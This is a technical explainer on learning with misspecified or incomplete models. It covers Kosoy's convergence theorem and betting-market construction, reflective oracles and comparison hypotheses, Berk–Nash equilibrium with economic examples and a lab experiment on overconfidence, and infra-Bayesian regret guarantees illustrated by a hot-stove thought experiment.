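Suppose the expert gives 1 and 3 a probability of one half each, but in fact 1 comes up 90% of the time and 3 the other 10%. The expert's loss is 0.69 nats per observation. Another expert gives 1 a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other three numbers. Its average loss is only 0.47 nats, so a learner with these two experts settles on the second and keeps giving even numbers a total probability of 13%, although they never occur. Both experts are awake on every round, so letting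 experts sleep doesn't help. This is the same as the two-bit problem, except that it occurs within a single observation.

Kosoy's solution is the *incomplete model*, a convex set of probability distributions over the whole sequence of observations. The incomplete model for the rule above contains every distribution in which all the numbers are odd, however often 1 and 3 appear. The incomplete model for the copying rule contains every distribution in which second bits copy first bits. Each set is convex because an average of two distributions that obey the rule also obeys it.

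An incomplete model can also set bounds on probabilities without specifying their exact values. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it outputs one of the three at random, regardless of the real state. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever process the sensor is measuring. The distributions that meet this condition form an incomplete model, which the analyst can use without knowing anything else about the process.

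### Kosoy's convergence theorem

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster that learns all of the true ones. Let M be a model in the list, and suppose that the true distribution μ belongs to M. Let Fₙ be the forecast after the first n observations, and let Mₙ be the set of forecasts that M still allows at that point. Then, with probability 1 under μ,

distance(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0

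The distance from Fₙ to a single allowed forecast is the largest difference between their expected values for any quantity in a class of bounded quantities that don't vary too sharply with the observations. The distance from Fₙ to Mₙ is the smallest of its distances to the allowed forecasts. The analyst also has to choose how far into the future to compare forecasts. If this scale were fixed at the start, forecasts would seem to converge automatically, because the unknown future would count for less and less of the whole sequence.

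In the two-bit example, the probability that the current pair will match approaches 1, as does the probability for the pair ten or a hundred places ahead. If several incomplete models are true of the same data, the forecasts converge to each of them. The true distribution can be any member of M, however complicated, and an adversary can choose the unrestricted bits after seeing the forecasts. A Bayesian learner with a well-specified model achieves stronger convergence, because its forecasts eventually become reliable arbitrarily far ahead.

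### A market in forecasts

Kosoy builds the forecaster as a market in which betting rules called *gamblers* trade at prices equal to the learner's forecasts. In a simplified example with two gamblers, a share pays 1 if the second bit matches the first and 0 otherwise. The share's price q is the probability the learner assigns to this match.

The first gambler relies on a model in which copies have a probability of at least 0.9, and buys 0.9 − q shares whenever the price q is below 0.9. The second relies on a model in which the probability is exactly 0.5, and sells q − 0.5 shares whenever q is above 0.5. Purchases equal sales when q is 0.7, so this is the learner's forecast. Each gambler trades 0.2 shares at that price. If the bits match, the first gambler makes 0.3 per share, or 0.06 in total, and the second loses the same amount.

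Suppose the second gambler can lose at most 1 and has to reduce its bets as it gets close to that limit. If every pair matches, its money runs out after 17 pairs. From then on the price must be at least 0.9, because at any lower price the first gambler would want to buy and nobody would sell. This puts the forecast in the range that the first model allows. The first gambler's profit stops at 1 because the second has no more to lose.

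The full construction has one gambler for each combination of an incomplete model and a margin of error, with the margins taken from a series of ever smaller values. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at each step there is a forecast that leaves the gamblers as a group with no profit, whatever happens next. Kosoy limits each gambler's losses and multiplies the kth gambler's bets by 1/k², so their total possible loss is finite. Since the group can't profit, no single gambler can make an unlimited profit.

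If a model is a convex set of distributions and a forecast lies outside it by more than a chosen margin, some bet has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. The model's gambler makes that bet. If the set were not convex, there might be no such bet. For example, suppose a model allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability that the next toss is heads, and the forecast is 0.5. A bet on heads loses on average if the probability is 0.25, and a bet on tails loses on average if it is 0.75.

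When the model is true, its gambler's expected profit on each bet is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. If the forecasts kept falling outside the model by more than the margin, the profits would almost certainly grow without limit, which the market prevents. So the forecasts have to approach the model. Some bets concern events far in the future, and the gambler could run out of money before they settle, even if the model is true. So it waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before making more.

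### What the market takes from logical induction

The idea of the market comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which aims to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Prices must be set so that no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and has limited losses can make an unlimited profit. If no fast method can predict the late digits of π, for example, the price of "this digit is a 7" has to approach 10 cents.

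Sleeping experts were an early step towards this market. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls presenting an algorithm in November 2015 in which hypotheses about logical statements could abstain on some days. In February 2016, Garrabrant realised that two seemingly separate goals would both follow if no gambler could make an unlimited profit.

Kosoy keeps the prices, the gamblers and the limits on losses, but replaces mathematical statements with sequences of observations that can be random. Forecasts cover the whole future sequence instead of a finite set of statements. Kosoy also drops the limits on computing time, so the theorem shows that a forecaster exists but not how to compute its forecasts.

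### An oracle that programs can ask about themselves

Kusum gets a similar result, with a bound on the errors, from a learner much closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction. It relies on sleeping being equivalent to copying the learner's forecasts. If a hypothesis could copy those forecasts for first bits and predict second bits itself, ordinary Bayesian updating would treat it as an expert that sleeps on first bits.

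The ordinary Solomonoff learner has no such hypothesis, because no program can compute the learner's forecasts. Giving the programs a standard oracle adds hypotheses to the class, but the best learner for the larger class makes forecasts that those programs still can't compute.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a different kind of oracle in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query it to check whether a given program, given the data so far, will output a 1 with probability greater than p. The program being evaluated may toss coins and query the same oracle. By trying different values of p, the querying program can find the probability as accurately as it needs to.

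Such questions can lead to a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output a 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer will be wrong. A *reflective oracle* avoids this because it can answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, the oracle has to answer yes half the time here. The program then outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is acceptable.

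The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns 1 a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The forecast probabilities then add up to one and need no normalising.

With a reflective oracle, the learner that averages over all these programs is itself one of them, so any other program can look up its forecasts and use them to make its own. Chiang and Wyeth use this in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior* to show that such a learner can compete with sleeping experts. They add that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apparently already knew of the connection, and Garrabrant's history dates the observation to November 2015.

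### The comparison hypothesis

Kusum considers rules that give a permitted range for the probability that the next bit is 1. When a rule makes no prediction, the range is 0 to 1. For each rule, Kusum builds a *comparison hypothesis*, which copies the learner's forecast if that forecast is within the range and otherwise uses the nearest end of the range.

Suppose a rule puts the probability of a copy between 0.85 and 0.95. The comparison hypothesis then makes these forecasts:

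| Event | Permitted range | Learner's forecast | Comparison hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit is 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Second bit copies it | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Second bit copies it (later pair) | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The comparison hypothesis is in the class, because a program with the oracle can look up the learner's forecast and move it to the nearest permitted value. The learner's total log loss can therefore exceed that of the comparison hypothesis by at most

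(K + C) ln 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule.

The first bits contribute nothing to this difference, because both forecasts are the same and so have the same loss whatever the bit turns out to be. Only the forecasts outside the permitted range matter. In the second row of the table, if the true probability of a copy is 0.9, the comparison hypothesis has a lower expected loss than the learner by 0.105 nats. Kusum shows that this advantage is always at least twice the square of the miss, where the miss is the distance from the learner's forecast to the range. Here the miss is 0.15, so the advantage has to be at least 0.045. Adding up over the whole sequence gives

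2 × expected sum of squared misses ≤ (K + C) ln 2

If K + C is 100 bits, the right-hand side is 69.3, so the expected sum of the squared misses is at most 34.7. Each miss of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such misses over the infinite sequence is at most about 3,466. On average, they make up at most 0.35% of the first million forecasts. For misses of more than 0.01, the bound is about 347,000. Because the expected sum is finite, the misses also shrink to zero with probability 1.

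This covers rules that involve chance. If second bits copy first bits with probability exactly 0.9, the range is the single number 0.9, and the learner's forecasts converge to 0.9 no matter how the first bits arise. It is still unknown whether the ordinary Solomonoff learner can do this.

The bound is stronger if the rule is certain. The comparison hypothesis then gives the correct copy a probability of 1 and has no loss on second bits, so the learner's total loss on them is at most 69.3 nats on every sequence that obeys the rule. Each forecast that gives the correct copy a probability below 0.9 has a loss of more than 0.105 nats, so the learner can make at most 657 such forecasts. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the rule, while the best known bound for the ordinary normalised learner grows exponentially with that length.

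Kusum extends the general bound to rules about the next m bits, such as a rule that at least one of the next ten bits will be a 1. These blocks of ten bits overlap, so the proof divides them into ten sets of non-overlapping blocks, which makes the bound roughly ten times larger. With K + C still at 100 bits, the expected number of misses of more than 0.1 is at most about 36,000.

### Calibration is a weaker test

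Kusum also proves that the learner is calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, the long-run share of those bits that turn out to be 1 will also be between 0.6 and 0.7. This share is a weighted average that gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range. The proof uses a different comparison hypothesis, which shifts the learner's forecasts slightly up or down. If the learner's forecasts were consistently too low, the version with higher forecasts would outperform it by a margin that grows without limit.

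But calibration doesn't ensure the learner finds the copying rule. In the two-bit example, a learner that has settled on B gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1. Half of the bits are 1s, so the learner is perfectly calibrated about individual bits even though it has missed the rule. The bound on misses is more useful here because it compares each forecast with what the rule allows at that point.

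### What an analyst can use

Sleeping experts is the only one of these methods that an analyst can readily run. No program can compute a reflective oracle, for the same reason that no program can compute the ordinary Solomonoff learner's forecasts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles that a program can approximate by a series of guesses. The guesses eventually settle, but there is no general way to tell when they have. A computer can run the algorithm for logical induction, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and its known convergence bounds are poor.

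Learning could also be slow. Kosoy's theorem gives no rate. Kusum's bound limits the number of misses but not when they occur, and nobody has worked out the constant C, so the figure of 100 bits is only an illustration. Each extra 10 bits in the rule's program adds about 347 to the bound on misses of more than 0.1.

With sleeping experts or Kosoy's market, the analyst also has to include the right partial rule in the list. An expert that gives copies a probability of 1 permanently loses all its weight the first time a copy fails. It is safer to allow for some errors. If one copy in a hundred fails, an expert that gives copies a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of only 0.13 nats on each second bit, compared with 0.69 for the coin. But a rule that requires only that copies have a probability of at least one half is too cautious, because a learner that always forecasts 0.5 already satisfies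 it.

The rule must also specify when it applies, using only what the learner has already observed. This is easy for second bits but hard for the supernova catalogue. An expert on type Ia supernovae could apply to the 1% of objects with a confirmed type. For the others, the learner must first infer the type, which again requires a model of the contaminants. These methods also forecast observations, so the astronomers would still need a way to estimate the expansion history of the universe from those forecasts.

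None of these guarantees covers decisions. A learner that has only the copying rule can bet safely on the second bit once it has observed the first, but it can't assign a single expected payoff to an action whose result depends on the first bit.

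## Learning while acting

A learner's beliefs affect its choices, and its choices affect what it sees next, so a false belief can produce evidence that supports it.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives the example of a seller who meets a new competitor each period. The seller produces one or two units, and the competitor sees this choice before also producing one or two. The seller's profit is its own output times (4.5 − total output). The competitor produces two units with probability 2/3 if the seller produces one, and 1/3 if the seller produces two. The seller wrongly assumes that competitors choose without seeing its output, so it tries to learn a single probability p that a competitor produces two units.

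Given p, the seller expects a profit of 2.5 − p from one unit and 3 − 2p from two, so it prefers two only if p is below one half. A seller who produces one unit finds that p is 2/3. It then expects 1.83 from one unit and 1.67 from two, so it keeps producing one, but two would actually earn 2.33 because competitors would cut back. A seller who produces two units finds that p is 1/3 and rightly keeps producing two. Both sellers make the same false assumption and become more certain as data arrive, but only the first earns less than it could.

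### A resting point for beliefs and actions

Esponda and Pouzo introduced *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to describe where such a learner can come to rest. It has two conditions:

- Every action the learner takes is the best one given its beliefs.
- The learner gives probability only to hypotheses with the lowest average KL divergence from the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often the learner takes it.

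The second condition makes the pseudo-true parameter depend on the learner's action. In the seller's case, the parameter is 2/3 for one action and 1/3 for the other, and both actions are equilibria.

If the learner's actions settle on a single choice, that choice must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But they may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist assumes that

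sales = α − β × price

with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The values that fit both prices, 42 and 4, lie outside these limits.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3. This predicts sales of 10 at the high price and revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price. If it always charges 10, every best fit predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so it lowers the price again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 10 in one period out of 36. The best fit is then α = 40 and β = 10/3, and both prices appear to earn 66.7. The monopolist never stops switching, but the share of periods at the high price approaches 1/36, because the high price looks better when the share is below that and the low price looks better when it is above.

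### How overconfidence spreads

In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018), a learner is certain of a false value for one quantity and tries to learn another. For example, suppose a manager's output each period is

ability + team quality − 0.8 × |freedom − team quality| + noise

where freedom is how much independence the manager gives the team. The best choice is to set freedom equal to the team's quality. Ability and team quality are both really 0, but the manager is certain that their own ability is 1. A manager with the right view of their ability would learn the team's quality exactly.

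The overconfident manager starts with freedom at 0, which is the right choice. They expect an output of 1 but get 0 on average. Since they don't doubt their ability, they conclude that the team's quality is −0.56, the value that would explain the shortfall. They reduce the team's freedom to match, which lowers average output to −0.44. The manager believes that freedom now suits the team, so they blame the team for the further loss. If they collect plenty of data before each change, their next estimates are −1.05 and −1.49, and the estimates eventually approach −5. At −5, they expect an output of 1 − 5 = −4. The loss from giving the team too little freedom is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so average output is also −4 and they have no reason to revise their estimate.

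Most of this error comes from the manager's freedom to act on what they learn. If company rules had kept freedom at 0, their estimate would have stopped at −0.56 and output would not have suffered. The error also grows when the choice matters more:

| Output lost per unit of mismatch | Estimated team quality, freedom fixed at 0 | Estimated team quality, manager adjusts freedom | Output lost after adjusting |
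|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.56 | −5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | −10 | 9 |

Heidhues and colleagues prove both patterns for a broad class of output functions, provided the best action doesn't rise with ability. They also prove that beliefs converge under further conditions. Their main convergence proof covers learners who maximise each period's output, and a second covers some who plan ahead. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) shows that in a forward-looking version of the model, more overconfidence still leads to less effort.

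Overconfidence can make someone give up a task they do well. Suppose the manager could take another job worth −2. At first they stay because they expect an output of 1. Later they expect only −4 and leave, although they could have got 0 by staying and choosing the right amount of freedom.

Underconfidence does much less damage. If the manager thinks their ability is −1, the first results are better than expected, so the manager raises their estimate of the team's quality to 5. They then give the team too much freedom, output falls, and they lower the estimate again. The estimate ends at 0.56, with a loss of 0.44. Heidhues and colleagues show that in this kind of model, the loss from underconfidence is never larger than the error about ability, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of that error.

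In some problems, the second error cancels the first. If output depends on effort and on the sum of the manager's ability and the team's quality, a manager who overrates their own ability by 1 will underrate the team by 1. They get the sum right, so they choose the right effort. An analyst who knows that one parameter is wrong should check whether the decision depends on that parameter separately or only on a combination that the data can determine.

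The error can also spread without any action. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) considers a person who is certain of one false value and learns about many others. Suppose the person measures two quantities, and the measurement errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. If they are certain that the first quantity is one unit higher than it is, its measurements will seem too low on average. They will infer that the measurements of the second quantity are also too low on average, and overestimate that quantity by half a unit.

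### Why the manager doesn't notice

Once the manager's estimate has settled at −5, comparing predictions with results reveals nothing wrong. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the differences between the two have exactly the distribution the learner expects from noise alone.

Trying a different action would reveal the fault. If the manager set freedom back to 0, they would expect an output of 1 − 5 − 4 = −8 but would get 0. The results at the two settings imply values of −0.56 and −5 for the team's quality, so no single value can explain both. The same kind of conflict exposed the faulty scale. The manager doesn't discover the conflict because they see no reason to try an action that looks so bad. An analyst can therefore learn more from a few deliberately varied actions than from a long record of the learner's preferred one.

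### A laboratory test

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) tested the theory on 171 men, mostly students in Bonn. The men took an intelligence test and then reported how well they thought they had done compared with the others. Seventy-nine overestimated their rank, 79 underestimated it and 13 were right.

They then had four tries to guess a hidden whole number N between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a score, with a little noise added:

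20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + N − 0.48 × |guess − N|)

A participant's rank was his true position on the test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each score. A participant who overrated himself would find the score disappointing and could blame the number. In control rounds, the later scores depended only on the first guess, so new guesses produced no new information.

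Overconfident participants guessed too low by this much on average:

| Guess | Normal rounds | Control rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Third | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The error grew only when participants could act on what they had learned. The increase from the second guess to the fourth is statistically significant, but the increase from the third to the fourth alone is not. Underconfident participants' second guesses were 3.1 too high, but their fourth guesses were only 1.6 too high, as the theory predicts.

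The effect on overconfident participants was about 40% smaller than predicted, mainly because some of them revised their opinion of themselves. Their average overestimate fell from 29 percentiles to 17. In a separate group of 155, the score depended on another person's test result. The last guesses of those who overrated that person were 1.1 closer to the number than those of men who overrated themselves. By the end, 18% of the men who had overrated themselves judged their rank correctly, compared with 27% of those who had overrated someone else. Among those who had underrated themselves, 30% ended up judging the rank correctly, compared with 18% of those who had underrated someone else. People seem reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves but readier to raise it. Since some did lower it, assuming that people are completely certain of their opinion overstates the harm. But the error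 still spread when participants were free to question the false belief and had a table to help them do it.

### Which mistakes last

A learner can't always stay at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, the most that customers will pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller considers only two ranges, 0 to 8 and 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The low range predicts 3/8 and the high range 5/8, so they fit equally well. A price of 5 is best if the high range is right, which makes it an equilibrium, but 4 is better if the low range is right. As with the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75, the seller's belief keeps swinging between the two. Eventually a run of customers who don't buy leads the seller to cut the price to 4. At that price the high range correctly predicts the share of customers who buy, so the seller eventually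 returns to 5.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a learner's actions can settle only on a choice that is optimal under every hypothesis tied for best fit. If a choice is strictly better than all others under every one of these hypotheses, it is also stable, meaning that a learner whose beliefs start close enough to them will settle on it with probability as close to 1 as desired.

Both of the first seller's outputs pass this stronger test. Either output can also become permanent from any prior that rules out no value of p, because the seller thinks its output has no effect on competitors. Early luck may therefore decide which one does. Patience doesn't help, because the seller believes it would learn the same thing about competitors whatever it produced.

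A learner might escape a wrong model by comparing it with others. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a learner who switches when a rival model makes the data more probable by some fixed factor. A wrong model can persist against every rival, including the true model, if it has an equilibrium in which its predictions are exactly right and the learner has some chance of staying there. The learner must also start with beliefs close to that equilibrium, since otherwise at least one rival would make it switch.

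The seller who produces one unit is in this position. Its model and the true one both assign probability 2/3 to competitors producing two units, so the data never favour the true model. The monopolist's model is easier to reject because it predicts average sales of 33.3 and 6.7 instead of 34 and 2. If the noise in sales has variance 1, the true model gains about 0.52 nats per period and would pass a threshold of 1,000 to 1 after about 13 periods.

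Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely to last than underconfidence, because the overconfident learner's errors reinforce each other. Extreme pessimism about the stock market is also more likely to last than extreme optimism, because optimists trade and see evidence that they are wrong, while pessimists stay out of the market and don't. Considering more rival models doesn't always help, because if their number is unlimited, a learner can abandon even the true model for one that happens to fit the noise.

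### Learners who suspect their models

Instead of looking for a better model, a learner can become more cautious when its current ones fit badly. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives each action the following value, averaged over the learner's hypotheses q:

minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × KL divergence of p from q]

The learner allows that the true distribution p may be worse than q, but gives less weight to distributions farther from q. The parameter λ measures how strongly the learner suspects misspecification, and it rises when the hypotheses fit past data poorly.

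For example, suppose one action yields 1 with certainty and another yields 3 or 0 with equal probability under the learner's only hypothesis. The risky action has a value of 1.39 when λ is 0.1 and 0.64 when λ is 1. The learner switches to the safe action when λ rises above about 0.48.

The learner's long-run behavior depends on how strictly it judges its model's fit. If it is too forgiving, it gradually stops suspecting that the model is wrong, and any choice it settles on is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A learner that is too strict ends up planning for the worst possible distribution. Lanzani recommends a rule between these, based on a likelihood-ratio test. With this rule, the learner's long-run payoff is at least what it could have guaranteed without any model, and it loses nothing by using the rule if the model is right.

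Under this rule, the learner may alternate between caution and risk. The model often explains the results of cautious actions well, so the learner becomes less suspicious of it and tries something riskier. If the model then predicts badly, the learner returns to caution. Lanzani suggests that this may cause cycles in monetary policy, and also cites a study of how people respond to complicated tax schedules. About 40% held beliefs that matched a straight-line simplification of the schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. This is consistent with people not fully trusting their simplified model, though there could be other reasons for the gap.

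### Guarantees that end at the edge of the class

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, which is how much more it loses than the best policy for its environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. One might hope that low regret throughout a large class of environments would carry over to environments outside it.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a counterexample. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the learner observes. Each observation is 0 or 1, and in every environment in the class, its probabilities depend only on the current action. The policy is to play Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to play X forever once the pattern breaks.

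In any environment in the class, the pattern soon breaks, and the policy's expected total loss is less than 2.2 however long it runs. If the observations do alternate, it loses 1 on every turn. Widening the class to include environments with a few hidden states would rule out this policy, but not a similar one that fails when the 1s fall on the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1). According to the post, the policy is contrived and ordinary training might never produce it, but the example still shows that a regret bound alone gives no protection outside the class.

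A Bayesian learner that chooses the best policy for its prior can also fail. Suppose that each observed 1 now adds another 10 to the learner's loss, and that the learner's actions have no effect on the observations, though the learner isn't sure of this. The observations spell out a Morse code message promising 1,000 turns of 0s if the learner plays Y until turn 1,000. The learner does so, but the promised 0s don't follow. A new message then makes the same promise for playing Y until turn 10,000, and so on.

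The learner keeps complying if its prior favours hypotheses in which such messages appear and are true, and if almost no other hypothesis predicts any messages. Each broken promise rules out one of these hypotheses, but the next message supports another. The learner can keep complying for about the first 18% of its expected lifetime, which is 1/(1 − γ) turns for a discount factor γ.

As in the two-bit problem, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the messages, and so does its false claim about what Y does. The learner lacks a hypothesis that predicts the same messages but on which they are false, which would fix this. According to the post, a prior that favours short programs should do better, since "the messages are false" is about as simple as "the messages are true", but nobody has proved this for learners that act.

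### Planning for the worst case

The learner with only the copying rule couldn't calculate an expected payoff that depended on the first bit. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and others developed, deals with this by planning for the worst case. For each action, an incomplete model allows a convex set of distributions over what happens next. The learner chooses the policy whose highest expected loss under the allowed distributions is smallest.

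Suppose an incomplete model puts the probability of observation 1 between 17% and 31% after action X. Its only constraint for action Y is that observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 carries a loss of 10 and the others carry none, the worst-case expected loss is 3.1 for X and 10 for Y, so the learner chooses X.

A learner with several incomplete models has to find out which are true. Its regret under a model is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss any policy could achieve. If the allowed distributions depend only on the current action, a simple policy brings the average regret per turn to zero. It plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others more and more rarely, but never stops. Suppose that under a true model, the best action has a worst-case loss of c. Its average loss can't stay above c, so if the action the learner currently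 prefers does worse than that, the learner will switch. The policy works even against an adversary who knows it.

Kosoy has also proved a version for environments with finitely many states, provided that the learner can always get from any state to any other. Like ordinary learning theory, the infra-Bayesian version has no good way to handle actions that can't be undone.

The guarantee covers some environments that no model in the class describes fully. In the square-free example, each 1 adds 10 to the learner's loss and playing Y adds 1. One true rule is that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0. An adversary bound only by this rule could put 1s on two thirds of the positions, for an average loss of 6.67 per turn. If the learner's policy played Y on the square-free sequence, the adversary could send that sequence instead. It has 1s on 61% of positions, so the learner would lose 6.08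 + 1 = 7.08 per turn. The policy would have a regret of at least 0.41 per turn under the rule, so a learner with low regret can't use it.

If the adversary can send a 1 every time, the same argument doesn't rule out the policy that fails on alternating bits. The learner would lose only 5 + 1 = 6 per turn on alternating bits, compared with 10 on a constant run of 1s. The failure doesn't change the worst case, so the regret bound allows it. An infra-Bayesian learner with a suitably lopsided prior can also be misled by the Morse code.

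### The hot stove

The post's main objection is that the guarantee can become empty when the learner has good luck. Suppose a learner knows only that touching a hot stove always burns its hand, for a loss of 1, and that the rest of the world may cause a loss of up to 10 a day. If it never touches the stove, its worst case is a loss of 10 a day. Now suppose it touches the stove whenever the rest of the world caused a loss of less than 5 the day before. An adversary would have to give up more than 5 in losses to cause a burn worth 1, so the worst case is still 10 a day and the regret is zero. But if the rest of the world happens to cause a loss of only 4 a day, this learner burns its hand every day.

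The problem goes away if the learner has another rule that explains most of the good luck, as it did for the square-free numbers. It is unclear how many such rules the learner would need. One suggested fix is to add models that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove, but the average must be taken over some period. Longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would violate a limit over any fixed period. A limit over the learner's whole life would introduce hypotheses that are too harmful to test, such as a stove that burns for half a lifetime and then turns things to gold.

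One commenter replied that a learner touches the stove to explore, which is necessary, and that early chemists also did things that looked foolish. The post's author answered that this learner has already been burned many times, and that it is odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee. The commenter granted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it unless some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

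The commenter also proposed a stricter standard, which would require policies to remain optimal when the environment includes a little random noise. Lucky days would then sometimes occur by chance, and touching the stove on those days would add to the expected loss. But the commenter saw a flaw in requiring the learner to converge to such a policy for the true model, because two incomplete models can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and the same policy need not be best for both. The commenter tentatively concluded that a learner with a rich enough prior may never rule out touching the stove, because some hypothesis in which touching it helps will always remain.
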